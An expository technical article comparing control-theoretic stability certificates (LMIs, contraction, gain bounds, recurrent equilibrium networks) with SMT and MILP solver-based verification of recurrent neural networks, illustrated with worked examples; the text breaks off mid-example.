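# Control-theoretic certificates and solver-based verifiers for recurrent neural networks: what each can prove

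## Recurrent networks and the two ways of proving things about them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory, its hidden state, from each item to the next. Engineers use such networks for speech recognition, forecasting, and controllers that must act on earlier events as well as the latest measurement. Some of these uses are safety-critical, and testing covers only the sequences that someone tries, so researchers also look for mathematical proofs about how a network behaves.

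Two research communities prove properties of recurrent networks. Control theorists compute a matrix or a set that guarantees stable behaviour for every input sequence of any length. Verification researchers give a solver one trained network and one precise requirement, and the solver returns either a proof that the requirement holds or an input sequence that violates it.

In its simplest form a recurrent network computes

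h' = σ(Wh + Uu + b),  y = Ch.

Here u is the current input, h and h' are the hidden states before and after the step, and y is the output. Training sets the matrices W, U and C and the vector b. The activation function σ acts on each component separately. Common choices are ReLU(x) = max(0, x) and tanh, an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. The hidden dimension is the number of components of h. More elaborate designs such as the LSTM add gates that control what the memory keeps, but the feedback through W alone makes proofs difficult.

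### Why feedback makes proof harder

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers once. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that an algorithm can always decide whether a feed-forward ReLU network meets a requirement built from linear inequalities and the usual logical connectives. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) notes that even simple questions of this kind are NP-complete, and that in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

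Approximation errors can accumulate in a recurrent network because each step feeds into the next. Most verification methods that scale replace the activation function with something simpler that encloses it. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU on that range equals 0.5 at 0, where the ReLU equals 0. In a feed-forward network, this error passes only through the remaining layers, but in a recurrent network it enters the hidden state, where W multiplies it and the next step adds more error. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, say this accumulation is why fast verifiers often fail on safe inputs. In their two-step example, they tighten the approximation at one neuron by treating its positive and negative ranges separately. They choose a neuron from the earlier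 step because its error passes through more of the computation, and this one change is enough for the proof to succeed.

Another drawback of enclosures is that a box drawn around the possible hidden states usually contains combinations of values that no input history can produce. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) warn in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a "violation" found at such a state may not correspond to anything the network can do.

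The other difficulty is that the number of steps may have no limit, as when a controller runs until somebody switches it off. Bollig shows that, with no limit on string length, no algorithm can decide for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden units and a sigmoid output whether some string over a finite alphabet drives the output to one half or above. The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, machines that move at random among finitely many states with probabilities that depend on the letter they read. For any such automaton, Bollig constructs a recurrent network that tracks the state probabilities exactly. The matching question about the automata is undecidable, so the question about networks is too.

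Knowing that the hidden state stays bounded does not help much either. With sigmoid activations it always does, but nearby trajectories can still separate rapidly within those bounds, which is chaos in the technical sense (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021, *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*).

### One neuron, two questions

A network with a single hidden neuron is enough to show how the two communities differ. The *fading unit* is

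h' = ReLU(0.5h + u),  y = h,

with h = 0 at the start and every input between −1 and 1. If the input is always 1, the states run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375. After t steps the state is 2 − 2^(1−t), so it approaches 2 and never arrives. If the input then drops to 0, the state halves at every step, and this is the fading.

Here are two things one might ask about it:

- How far apart can two input sequences drive the output, at any length?
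- Does the output exceed 1.9 within five steps?

A control theorist would naturally ask for a bound on sensitivity, meaning how much the outputs can differ between two input sequences, without fixing a threshold or a sequence length. If the inputs never differ by more than d, the outputs always differ by less than 2d, because each step halves the existing gap and adds at most d, and the ReLU cannot widen the gap. This argument holds for sequences of any length.

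A solver is well suited to checking whether the output can exceed 1.9. Five inputs of 1 give an output of 1.9375, so they are a counterexample to any claim that the output stays at or below 1.9.

Neither answer can replace the other. The all-zero input sequence keeps the output at 0, and any other allowed sequence differs from it by at most 1 at each step, so the sensitivity bound shows that the output stays below 2. This bound holds for all time, but it is too loose to show whether the output can exceed 1.9. A solver that checks only four steps can prove that the output stays at or below 1.9 during those steps, because the largest reachable value is 1.875, but the output can exceed 1.9 one step later.

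### What counts as a proof

A *specification* consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then satisfy. An example is "If every input lies between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 1.9." The *horizon* is the number of time steps that the claim covers, and it may be unbounded. For the fading unit, this specification is true at horizon four and false at horizon five. If the bound is 2 instead of 1.9, it is true at every horizon. Much of the verification literature deals with local robustness, which requires that the predicted class of a given correctly classified input sequence stay the same when every item in the sequence may change by at most some small ε.

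A *certificate* is a mathematical object whose checked properties imply a guarantee. The interval from 0 to 2 is a certificate for the fading unit. If h lies in this interval and u is at most 1, then 0.5h + u is at most 2, and the ReLU keeps the result from going below 0, so h' also lies in the interval. Since the state starts at 0, which is in the interval, this one-step check proves that the state stays there at every step. The proof is valid regardless of how the interval was found.

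A method is *sound* if it never proves a false claim, and *complete* if it always settles the question it is given. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require every formal method to be sound. Tools compromise on completeness instead, because no program can decide for every other program whether it is correct. Toolmakers therefore give up full automation, restrict the programs their tools accept, or leave some questions unanswered. Urban and Miné also caution that soundness may hold only for idealised arithmetic, which uses exact real numbers where the running software uses rounded ones. This caution also applies to neural networks, since they run on rounded numbers too.

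*Conservatism* is the gap between what is true of a network and what a method can prove about it. The sensitivity bound for the fading unit is conservative for some inputs. If one copy receives the constant input 1 and another the constant input −1, the inputs differ by 2, so the bound allows the outputs to differ by up to 4, but the second copy stays at 0 and the first stays below 2. The bound is nearly exact for two sequences that both stay close to 1, so the conservatism of a certificate can depend on the inputs.

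### What the solvers take in and return

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a formula made of arithmetic constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not". It returns values that make the formula true or reports that none exist. A ReLU with input z fits this format well, because either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z. To verify a property, the user writes down the network, the input condition and the *opposite* of the desired output condition. Values that satisfy all three are a counterexample, and a report of "unsatisfiable" proves the property. Jacoby and colleagues pose questions about recurrent networks the same way and add a bound on the number of steps.

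A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver takes linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and usually a linear quantity to maximise. It returns the best achievable value and an assignment that achieves it, or reports that the constraints contradict each other. For each ReLU at each step, a variable restricted to 0 or 1 indicates which side of zero the ReLU's input falls on. If the goal were to maximise the fifth output of the fading unit, the solver would return 1.9375 and five inputs of 1. A solver stopped early still gives an upper bound on the best value, and sometimes that bound already proves the specification.

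The unknowns in a semidefinite program are matrices. Its characteristic constraint is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every vector x, where M is a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns. The solver returns matrices that satisfy the constraints or evidence that none exist. Without its activation function and inputs, the network is h' = Wh, and the solver can search for a symmetric matrix P such that hᵀPh is positive for every nonzero h and shrinks at every step. Control theorists call hᵀPh a Lyapunov function, and it behaves like an energy. A suitable P exists exactly when all trajectories converge to zero. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) starts from this fact. The program doesn't involve time, so a longer horizon requires no extra computation.

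With the activation function σ back in the network, finding a P still proves stability, but the network may be stable even if the program finds none. This is because the analyst replaces σ with a quadratic inequality that it always satisfies, and P must work for everything that satisfies the inequality. Lessard and colleagues encountered this limit with the Heavy-ball method, an optimization algorithm that, like a recurrent network, has a linear update in a loop with a nonlinear function. Their program could not certify the algorithm once the ratio of greatest to least curvature in the function being minimised passed 18. This didn't prove that the algorithm fails, but it led them to construct a function with ratio 25 and prove by separate analysis that the algorithm misses its minimum. By contrast, an SMT solver that refutes a specification also provides a counterexample.

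### Where the two traditions came from

The control tradition goes back to about 1890, when Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that a linear differential equation is stable if and only if a matrix like P exists. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994) describes what followed. In the 1940s, Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union applied Lyapunov's idea to control systems with one nonlinear part in the actuator, the component that moves the machine. They solved the inequalities by hand, which limited them to second- or third-order systems.

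Their problem became known as absolute stability. The engineer knows only that the graph of the nonlinear part lies in a sector, a region between two straight lines through the origin, and wants the system to be stable for every nonlinearity in that sector. *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (Scholl, 2026) gives the core of the argument in modern form. One describes the sector by a quadratic expression w that is nonnegative inside it, then looks for a function V of the state whose rate of change is at most −w. V cannot grow while the nonlinearity stays in its sector. Proving that the state converges requires a slightly stricter condition.

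Popov presented a graphical test for such systems at the first world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control in 1960. *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021) reports that Popov, an electrical engineer, reached it through frequency responses, without Lyapunov functions. Yakubovich and Kalman connected the two approaches. The graphical tests worked for larger systems but were not useful for more than one nonlinearity, and a recurrent network has one for every hidden neuron. Computation removed that obstacle. In 1971 Jan Willems wrote that "the basic importance of the LMI seems to be largely unappreciated" and wondered whether algorithms could exploit it. Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii did so in 1982, for systems with several nonlinearities, and in 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed the interior-point methods that made LMIs fast to solve.

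Willems also introduced dissipativity, the principle that a system cannot store more energy than its surroundings supply. It extends Lyapunov's reasoning to systems with inputs and yields bounds on how strongly a system amplifies them. Megretski and Rantzer later brought many descriptions of nonlinear parts into one framework, integral quadratic constraints, which need to hold only when summed over time. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats a recurrent network as a system of Lur'e's type, with linear dynamics in a loop with activation functions. The ReLU fits this framework because its graph lies between the lines of slope 0 and slope 1. These methods were built for physical feedback loops that run indefinitely and whose parts engineers know imperfectly, so their guarantees tend to cover whole families of systems and all of time.

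Verification began as an effort to prove that particular computer programs are correct. Urban and Miné find the idea in Alan Turing's work from the late 1940s. Floyd, Hoare and Naur turned it into a discipline in the late 1960s, with pen-and-paper proofs about tiny programs. Loops were a central difficulty because they may run any number of times. The standard remedy is an inductive invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. For the fading unit, the interval from 0 to 2 provides such an invariant.

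In the 1980s Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, invented model checking, which explores every state of a finite model. It is sound and complete for that model, and it worked especially well on hardware, which is finite. For software, bounded model checking examines only runs of a fixed length, so it finds errors near the start of a run but cannot prove that none occur later. SMT solvers automated much of program proof. In one avionics project that Urban and Miné describe, the solver proved 95% of the proof obligations without human help.

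These tools analyze the exact program they are given, and a programmer can use a counterexample to find and fix a bug. The direct way to apply them to a recurrent network is to copy the network once per time step and verify the copies as a single feed-forward network. Jacoby and colleagues instead use an older method for verifying loops. They treat the network as the body of a loop and search for an inductive invariant that bounds its memory at each step, so the network they verify is almost the same size as the original.

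## The case for control-theoretic certificates: one proof for every input and every length

Manchester and colleagues argue for certificates because a trained recurrent network will run on unknown future inputs, usually from an unknown starting state. A useful guarantee therefore has to hold for all possible inputs and starting states.

### From a network to one matrix inequality

The method compares two copies of the same network. Let Δh be the difference between their hidden states before a step, Δh' the difference after it, and Δu and Δy the differences between their inputs and outputs. A bound on Δy in terms of Δu that holds for any inputs to the two copies covers every pair of input sequences.

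The analyst first separates the linear part of the network from the activations. If v is the input to the activations, then v = Wh + Uu + b and y = Ch are linear, and only h' = σ(v) is nonlinear. Subtracting one copy of the network from the other removes the bias b and leaves Δv = WΔh + UΔu and Δy = CΔh.

The exact shape of σ now drops out of the argument. The analyst keeps one fact about it: a line through any two points of its graph has a slope between 0 and 1. ReLU and tanh both have this property, and so do the other common activation functions, sometimes after rescaling. It means that the gap leaving a neuron has the same sign as the gap entering it and is no larger. For neuron i, this gives

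Δh'ᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δh'ᵢ) ≥ 0.

This *quadratic constraint* takes the place of the activation function in the proof.

Next comes a *storage function*, V = ΔhᵀPΔh, where P is a positive definite matrix that the solver has to find. V measures how far apart the two copies are, much as energy measures how far a spring is from rest. The aim is to show that at every step

(increase in V) + |Δy|² ≤ γ²|Δu|².

In words, a gap between the inputs must pay for any gap in the outputs and for any growth in storage. This only has to be true of differences that the network can produce, and the slope conditions describe those. The analyst therefore gives each neuron a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for P, the weights and γ² such that

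Δh'ᵀPΔh' − ΔhᵀPΔh + |CΔh|² − γ²|Δu|² + 2 Σ λᵢΔh'ᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δh'ᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δh, Δh' and Δu, including combinations that no network could produce. For the real network the last sum is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it, and what remains is the desired one. Control theorists call this device the S-procedure. Once WΔh + UΔu replaces Δv, the left side is a quadratic expression whose coefficients depend linearly on P, the weights and γ². The condition is therefore an LMI, and a semidefinite solver can look for all the unknowns together while making γ as small as possible.

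Time enters only at the end. Adding up the step inequality from step 0 to step T cancels every intermediate value of V, because the storage at the end of one step is the storage at the start of the next. The final storage cannot be negative, so one can drop it. If both copies start in the same state, the initial storage is zero, and the result is

Σ|Δy|² ≤ γ² Σ|Δu|²

for every T. Vahedi Noori and colleagues apply the same summation to a single trajectory instead of a pair. They obtain a bound on output energy in terms of input energy, and a proof that the state goes to zero when the input does.

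Because the argument uses only the slopes of σ, one certificate covers every activation function with slopes in that range. It would survive a switch from ReLU to tanh, or to a piecewise-linear approximation of tanh on a cheap chip. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, call the corresponding property absolute contractivity, after the absolute stability that Lur'e studied. For the plain network above, they reduce contraction to the condition that

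−α²ΔhᵀPΔh + 2Δh'ᵀQWΔh + Δh'ᵀ(P − 2Q)Δh' ≤ 0

for all Δh and Δh'. Here Q is a diagonal matrix holding the neurons' weights, and α, which must be below 1, is the factor by which the gap shrinks at each step. They also show that it pays to use the fact that activations never decrease. An analyst who assumes only slopes between −1 and 1 has to reject some weight matrices that this condition accepts.

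### The fading unit by hand

For the fading unit, h' = ReLU(0.5h + u), write a for the difference between the two states and b for the difference between the two inputs, and take 2a² as the storage. The ReLU cannot widen a gap, so the next difference a' satisfies |a'| ≤ |0.5a + b|. The increase in storage, plus a², minus 4b², is then

2a'² − 2a² + a² − 4b² ≤ 2(0.5a + b)² − a² − 4b² = −0.5(a − 2b)².

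The right side is never positive. This is the step inequality with γ = 2, so the incremental gain is at most 2.

A solver would reach the same proof without the insight about gaps. It would look for numbers p, λ and γ² such that

pa'² − pa² + a² − γ²b² + 2λa'(0.5a + b − a') ≤ 0

for all a, a' and b. The smallest possible γ² is 4, with p = 2 and λ = 2, and the left side then equals −(a − a')² − (a' − 2b)². Anyone can check the certificate by multiplying out two squares.

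The number 2 also appeared in the section above on the two questions, but there it related the largest output gap to the largest input gap. The new bound compares the total energies of the gaps over time. Its factor of 2 cannot be lowered, because if one copy receives 1 forever and the other 0.9, their states approach 2 and 1.8, and the output gap settles at twice the input gap. The bound is loose for short-lived differences. If one copy receives a single 1 followed by zeros and the other receives only zeros, the outputs differ by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The squares of these gaps add up to 4/3, while the bound allows 4.

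The same inequality proves contraction. When both copies receive identical inputs, b is 0, so the storage falls to a quarter of its value at each step and the gap halves. For example, if the copies start at 0 and 2 and both receive 1 at every step, the first four gaps are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Contraction also leads to the invariant interval from 0 to 2. Each step halves the state and adds at most 1, so a state of size at most 2 stays within that bound. No shorter interval starting at 0 is invariant, because an input of 1 moves any state c below 2 to 0.5c + 1, which is greater than c.

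The same argument works for larger networks. We can measure the length of a state h as the square root of hᵀPh. If each step shrinks gaps by a factor α in this measure, and one step from the zero state reaches a length of at most c for every allowed input, then the states of length at most c/(1 − α) form an invariant ellipsoid. For the fading unit, c is 1 and α is 0.5, which again gives a bound of 2.

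### What each certificate guarantees

The three guarantees are easy to run together, so here they are in exact form.

- **Contraction:** there are constants K and α, with α below 1, such that two copies with the same inputs are at most Kαᵗ times their initial distance apart after t steps. This holds for every input sequence and every pair of starting states.
- **Incremental gain at most γ:** for every pair of input sequences and every T, Σ|Δy|² ≤ γ²Σ|Δu|² + d. The number d depends only on the two starting states, and it is zero when they coincide.
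- **Invariant set:** if the state starts in the set and every input lies in the allowed range, the state never leaves the set.

Contraction and gain bounds place no limit on the size of the inputs, whereas an invariant set belongs to one particular input range.

Contraction alone can be a weak guarantee. It makes the influence of the starting state die away exponentially but, as the robot control paper *BoBDeLaN* (2026) points out, does not quantify sensitivity to different inputs. If u is replaced by 1000u in the fading unit, the gap between two copies with the same inputs still halves at every step, but the incremental gain rises to 2000. In *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) prove that every network in the contracting family they construct has some finite gain, but the gain is not guaranteed to be small unless the designer specifies a particular bound.

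A gain bound limits only the outputs, so two copies of the network could differ forever in a component of the hidden state that does not affect the output. In practice, one computation often proves both properties, because the LMIs that these researchers use for a gain bound also imply contraction. An invariant set is the loosest of the three in one respect, because it keeps the state within limits but allows any behaviour inside them.

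### Why one equilibrium is the wrong reference

In much of classical stability theory, one picks an equilibrium, a state at which the system stays put, and proves that every trajectory returns to it. The equilibrium is usually the origin. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider this approach inappropriate for learned models with inputs. A classical Lyapunov function measures distance from a solution that the analyst already knows, but every new input sequence creates a new solution.

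For linear systems the distinction makes no difference, because the gap between two solutions obeys the same equation as a solution without input. One more neuron shows how badly this fails once there is an activation function. Take

h' = ReLU(−3h + u).

With no input, the state reaches 0 within two steps from any starting point and stays there, so 0 is a stable equilibrium. With the input held at 1, a copy that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A copy that starts at 1 does the same one step out of phase, so the gap between them stays at 1. A copy that starts at 0.25 never moves. The interval from 0 to 1 is also an invariant set for inputs between −1 and 1. The unit therefore has a bounded state and a stable equilibrium, yet its response to a constant input depends forever on where it started. Manchester and colleagues give the double pendulum as a physical example. Its energy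 is a Lyapunov function in the weak sense that it never increases, but its motion can still be chaotic.

Relying on an equilibrium also poses a practical problem. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) note that nonzero biases can move a feedback system's equilibrium or remove it. An incremental proof compares trajectories with one another, so it doesn't need an equilibrium, but it doesn't prove that one exists either. Wang and colleagues construct a time-varying system that passes their test and whose trajectories all approach each other without approaching any fixed point. However, if one trajectory converges to a point, all the others must converge to the same point.

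Storage functions of two states suit this kind of stability in general. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) characterises incremental stability and contraction in discrete time through Lyapunov functions. Analysts accept the extra restriction to quadratic functions because it leads to an LMI. The incremental approach also can't use some stronger constraints linking different neurons, which Revay and colleagues point out are valid for a single trajectory but fail for the difference between two.

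### Building the certificate into the network

A trained network whose LMI has no solution may still be safe, and the designer gets no hint of how to repair it. It would be better to train only among networks that have a certificate, but the set of such networks is not convex. Manchester and colleagues show this with two stable linear models. One matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), and the other has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). The average of the two matrices is unstable, and some states grow by a factor of 1.25 at every step. A training algorithm that moves in a straight line from one stable model to another can therefore pass through unstable ones.

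The remedy is to write the model with a redundant matrix on the left, as Eh' = Fh plus further terms. Each model then has many descriptions, and the new matrices replace the products of unknowns that made the problem nonconvex. Revay and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks in this form. They added a penalty to the training objective that becomes infinite at the edge of the certified set, and checked at every update that the model was still inside the set. Each training epoch took twice as long as for an LSTM.

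*Recurrent equilibrium networks* (RENs), which the same researchers introduced in 2021, do away with the edge. A REN has the form

h' = Ah + B₁w + B₂u + b₁,  w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁h + D₁₂u + b₂),

and its output is another linear combination of h, w and u. The vector w holds the outputs of the activations. It appears on both sides of its equation, so the network has to solve for an equilibrium within each time step, and this gives the design its name. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the program can compute them in order without solving anything. Revay and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between this acyclic version and the full one.

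The guarantee comes from reversing the usual procedure, which is to choose the weights, assemble a matrix H from the weights and the certificate, and test whether H is positive definite. In a REN, the training algorithm adjusts a free matrix X, and the program sets H = XᵀX + εI for a small positive ε, which makes H positive definite for any X. The program then extracts the weights, P and the λ's from the blocks of H.

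A linear model with one state, h' = kh, shows why this works. H has two diagonal entries p and q and an off-diagonal entry r, and the construction sets k = −r/((p + q)/2). Because H is positive definite, |r| is less than √(pq), which is at most the average of p and q. So k lies strictly between −1 and 1, and the model is stable for every choice of X. In the full construction, ordinary gradient descent can move X anywhere, and every network along the way is contracting. A similar construction enforces a gain bound that the designer chooses beforehand, and neither construction requires checking the finished network.

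*RobustNeuralNetworks.jl* (Barbara, Revay and colleagues, 2023) implements this as a software package that works with standard training tools. They identify the conversion from free parameters to weights as the main computational bottleneck, because it inverts a matrix whose number of entries grows with the square of the model's dimension. An application that calls the network many times between parameter updates can convert once and store the result.

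The family is large. It contains every stable linear system, every feed-forward network and all the sets of contracting recurrent networks that researchers had described before. Whether a certified network can also be accurate is an empirical matter, and Revay and colleagues tested it on vibration data from an F-16 fighter. A shaker under the wing excited the aircraft's structure, three accelerometers recorded the response, and the networks had to predict the recordings from the shaker's input. All models had about 118,000 parameters. The researchers trained on four experiments, tested on three others, and then used gradient ascent to look for the pair of input sequences that produced the largest gain. The acyclic RENs gave these results:

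| Guaranteed gain bound | Largest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The search gives a lower limit on the true gain and the certificate gives an upper limit, so the true gain of the most restricted model lies between 8.8 and 10. This is a tight bound for a network of this size. When the certified bound is 100, the search finds a gain far below it, and the experiment does not show whether the certificate is loose or the search missed a worse pair.

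Greater robustness reduces accuracy here, and the error nearly doubles from the last row to the first. The RENs still typically had about a tenth of the sensitivity of a standard recurrent network, and those with loose bounds predicted slightly better than an LSTM. On a second benchmark, an electronic circuit, their sensitivity was about a hundredth of the standard network's. The guarantee covers sensitivity, not correctness, since a network that ignores its input has a gain of zero but predicts nothing useful.

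Contraction does sometimes imply correctness. An *observer* is a program that estimates the full state of a physical system from a few measurements. If the observer is contracting and the true sequence of states is one of its possible trajectories, then every other trajectory converges to it. Revay and colleagues trained a REN as an observer for a simulated reaction-diffusion process of the kind that occurs in combustion. It estimated 51 values along a line from one measurement in the middle. The estimates started at 0 while the true values were 1, and the error soon fell to nearly zero. A plain simulation that started from the same wrong values did not converge to the true ones.

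A learned observer will not match the physics exactly. If it is off by at most e per step, the estimation error eventually stays below 2e/(1 − α) times a constant that depends on P. This bound requires the per-step error to stay within e over the whole operating range, and training data can only provide an estimate of e.

Other groups have since adopted the design. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses RENs in flight control, and *BoBDeLaN* uses gain-bounded RENs to infer context for a robot's controller. *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design* (2026) calls RENs the most notable of the approaches that satisfy such conditions by construction, but describes a trade-off in which a model that must contract faster may have less gain. Solving the equilibrium layer iteratively is also slow. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and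 Manchester (2025) replaced the layer with an ordinary deep network whose output never changes by more than its input does. This made training and inference up to ten times faster, with similar performance.

For continuous-time networks, Gokhale and colleagues found a formula that produces exactly the weight matrices that satisfy their contraction condition. They used it in an image classifier whose output depends on the state a recurrent network settles into. With 134,000 parameters, the classifier labeled 78.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 74.0% for an earlier design of this kind with 172,000 parameters.

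### Parts known only by a bound

A network that controls a machine is one part of a loop, and engineers seldom have an exact model of the rest. They may know only that a thruster delivers between 95% and 105% of the force that the controller commands. Let p be the commanded force and q = δp the error, where δ is some unknown number between −0.05 and 0.05. For any two runs with the same δ,

0.05²|Δp|² − |Δq|² ≥ 0.

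This is a quadratic constraint like the one for the activations, and it enters the LMI in the same way, with its own weight. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the result holds for every thruster in the range.

Some components satisfy such an inequality only in total. A one-step delay, for example, can have a large output when its input is zero, so no bound holds step by step. But the total energy of its output up to any time cannot exceed the total energy of its input. This is an *integral quadratic constraint* (IQC), and it is enough because the proof sums over time anyway. Vahedi Noori and colleagues distinguish "hard" IQCs, which hold for the sum up to any time, from "soft" ones, which hold only in the limit. Hard IQCs fit the argument above directly, since it makes a claim about every T. To express constraints that involve past values, the analyst adds a small linear filter that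 stores those values and lets the storage function depend on the filter's state too. Wang and colleagues list saturating actuators, time delays and unmodelled dynamics among the things IQCs can describe.

Suppose the fading unit's feedback weight is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and may drift within that range. The next gap is then at most 0.6|a| + |b|. With 2.5a² as the storage, the increase in storage, plus a², minus 6.25b², is at most −0.6(|a| − 2.5|b|)², so the incremental gain is at most 2.5 instead of 2. A unit whose weight is 0.6 comes arbitrarily close to this bound, so no smaller bound holds for the whole family.

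Wang and colleagues applied the method to a simulated spacecraft docking problem. A 12 kg craft approaches another in two dimensions, and its state has two relative positions and two relative velocities. A conventional linear controller steers it, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons adds a correction. The network is feed-forward, but the loop is recurrent because the spacecraft's motion carries a state from each step to the next. Each of the two thrust channels has its own unknown gain error of up to 5%, and a disturbance force also acts on the craft.

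The full LMI certifies an incremental gain of 1.15 from the disturbance to the state. This means that for any two flights with the same starting point and thruster errors, the total energy of the difference between their states is at most 1.15² times that of the difference between their disturbances, however long the flights last. A simpler proof, which replaces the whole network with one bound on its sensitivity, gives 1.79 at best because that bound leaves out how the network and the spacecraft interact. A compromise that keeps the semidefinite program small for deep networks gives 1.23. Wang and colleagues took the dynamics from an established benchmark and designed the controller themselves, so the example demonstrates the method on about 500 neurons but does not certify a controller used in flight.

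## The case for solver-based verification: the exact specification, with a proof or a counterexample

An incremental gain of 1.15 limits how much disturbances can alter a docking flight. The engineer may also need to know whether the craft can hit the station within the next ten steps, and a gain bound is often too loose to settle that. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) address such questions in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. They want a guarantee that a system never enters a state its designers regard as a bug, and a method that always reaches an answer.

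They model an agent and its environment as a loop. At each step, a recurrent ReLU network receives an observation, which may be incomplete, and returns an action. A transition function then gives the environment's next state. One of their example specifications requires a cart on a track 100 units long to be at most 10 units from the start after five steps. For specifications with a fixed number of steps, their procedure is sound and complete. If the specification is false, the procedure returns a concrete run that violates it, which the engineer can replay on the actual network.

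### Unrolling the network

The procedure begins by *unrolling* the network, that is, by making the copy for each time step mentioned earlier. Over three steps, the fading unit becomes

h₃ = ReLU(0.5 ReLU(0.5 ReLU(u₁) + u₂) + u₃).

The unrolled network is an ordinary feed-forward network with three inputs. Akintunde and colleagues prove that it gives the same output as the recurrent network on every input sequence of the chosen length, so a proof or a counterexample for one is valid for the other.

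A feed-forward network takes in all its inputs at the first layer, but this one doesn't use u₃ until the third step, so extra nodes have to carry u₃ forward. Akintunde and colleagues offer two ways to do this. "Input on start" multiplies every input by its weights at the beginning and carries the results. "Input on demand" carries the raw inputs and multiplies each one at the step that uses it, so it carries fewer values if the hidden state has more components than the input.

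In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) define each layer's values at step t directly from its own values at step t − 1 and those of the layer below at step t, without constructing the unrolled network. This takes fewer variables and also works for networks with several recurrent layers. The number of variables still grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the solving time can grow much faster.

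### One binary variable for each ReLU

The ReLUs are now the only nonlinear parts of the network. To write y = ReLU(z) for a MILP solver, one needs a lower bound L < 0 and an upper bound U > 0 on z, and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Four linear inequalities are enough:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ Uδ,  y ≤ z − L(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Combined with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and since y ≥ 0, z is nonnegative. If δ is 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z cannot be positive. The two values of δ therefore give exactly the two pieces of the ReLU.

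The solver usually starts with an easier, relaxed problem in which δ may take any value between 0 and 1. The inequalities then allow y to be as large as U(z − L)/(U − L). This is the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU between L and U, so the relaxed problem has the approximation error described earlier. If the relaxed problem has no solution that violates the specification, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks a δ, sets it to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and repeats the process in each. Tighter values of L and U reduce the approximation error, so the solver needs fewer branches. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no δ.

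Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, obtain L and U by *bound propagation*, which pushes intervals through the network one step at a time. They show what it can and cannot do on a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z' = ReLU(z + y₁ − y₂),

with z = 0 at the start. Bound propagation finds that y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, so its upper limit on z rises by 1 at every step. After three steps the limit is 3, and the method can't prove that z is at most 2. In reality z never leaves 0, because x₂ − x₁ is never larger than x₁ + x₂ and so y₁ never exceeds y₂. The intervals lose this fact because they treat y₁ and y₂ as if they were unrelated. The MILP contains the shared inputs and proves the claim.

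Bound propagation still helps here by showing that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ needs no binary variable. Hosseini and colleagues call this step adaptive splitting. Their tool first runs bound propagation alone and calls the MILP solver only when the bounds are too loose.

### Proofs that hold at every length

Unrolling settles one horizon at a time, but an inductive invariant removes the limit. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, write the requirements as three formulas for a solver to check:

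- **Base case:** every initial state satisfies the invariant.
- **Step case:** if a state satisfies the invariant and the input is allowed, the next state satisfies it too.
- **Safety:** no state that satisfies the invariant is an error state.

None of these formulas involves more than one step of the network, so nobody has to unroll it.

The obvious candidate for an invariant is the specification itself, but a true specification can fail the step case. Take a network with two neurons, where the first stores the latest input and the second copies the first:

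a' = ReLU(u),  b' = ReLU(a).

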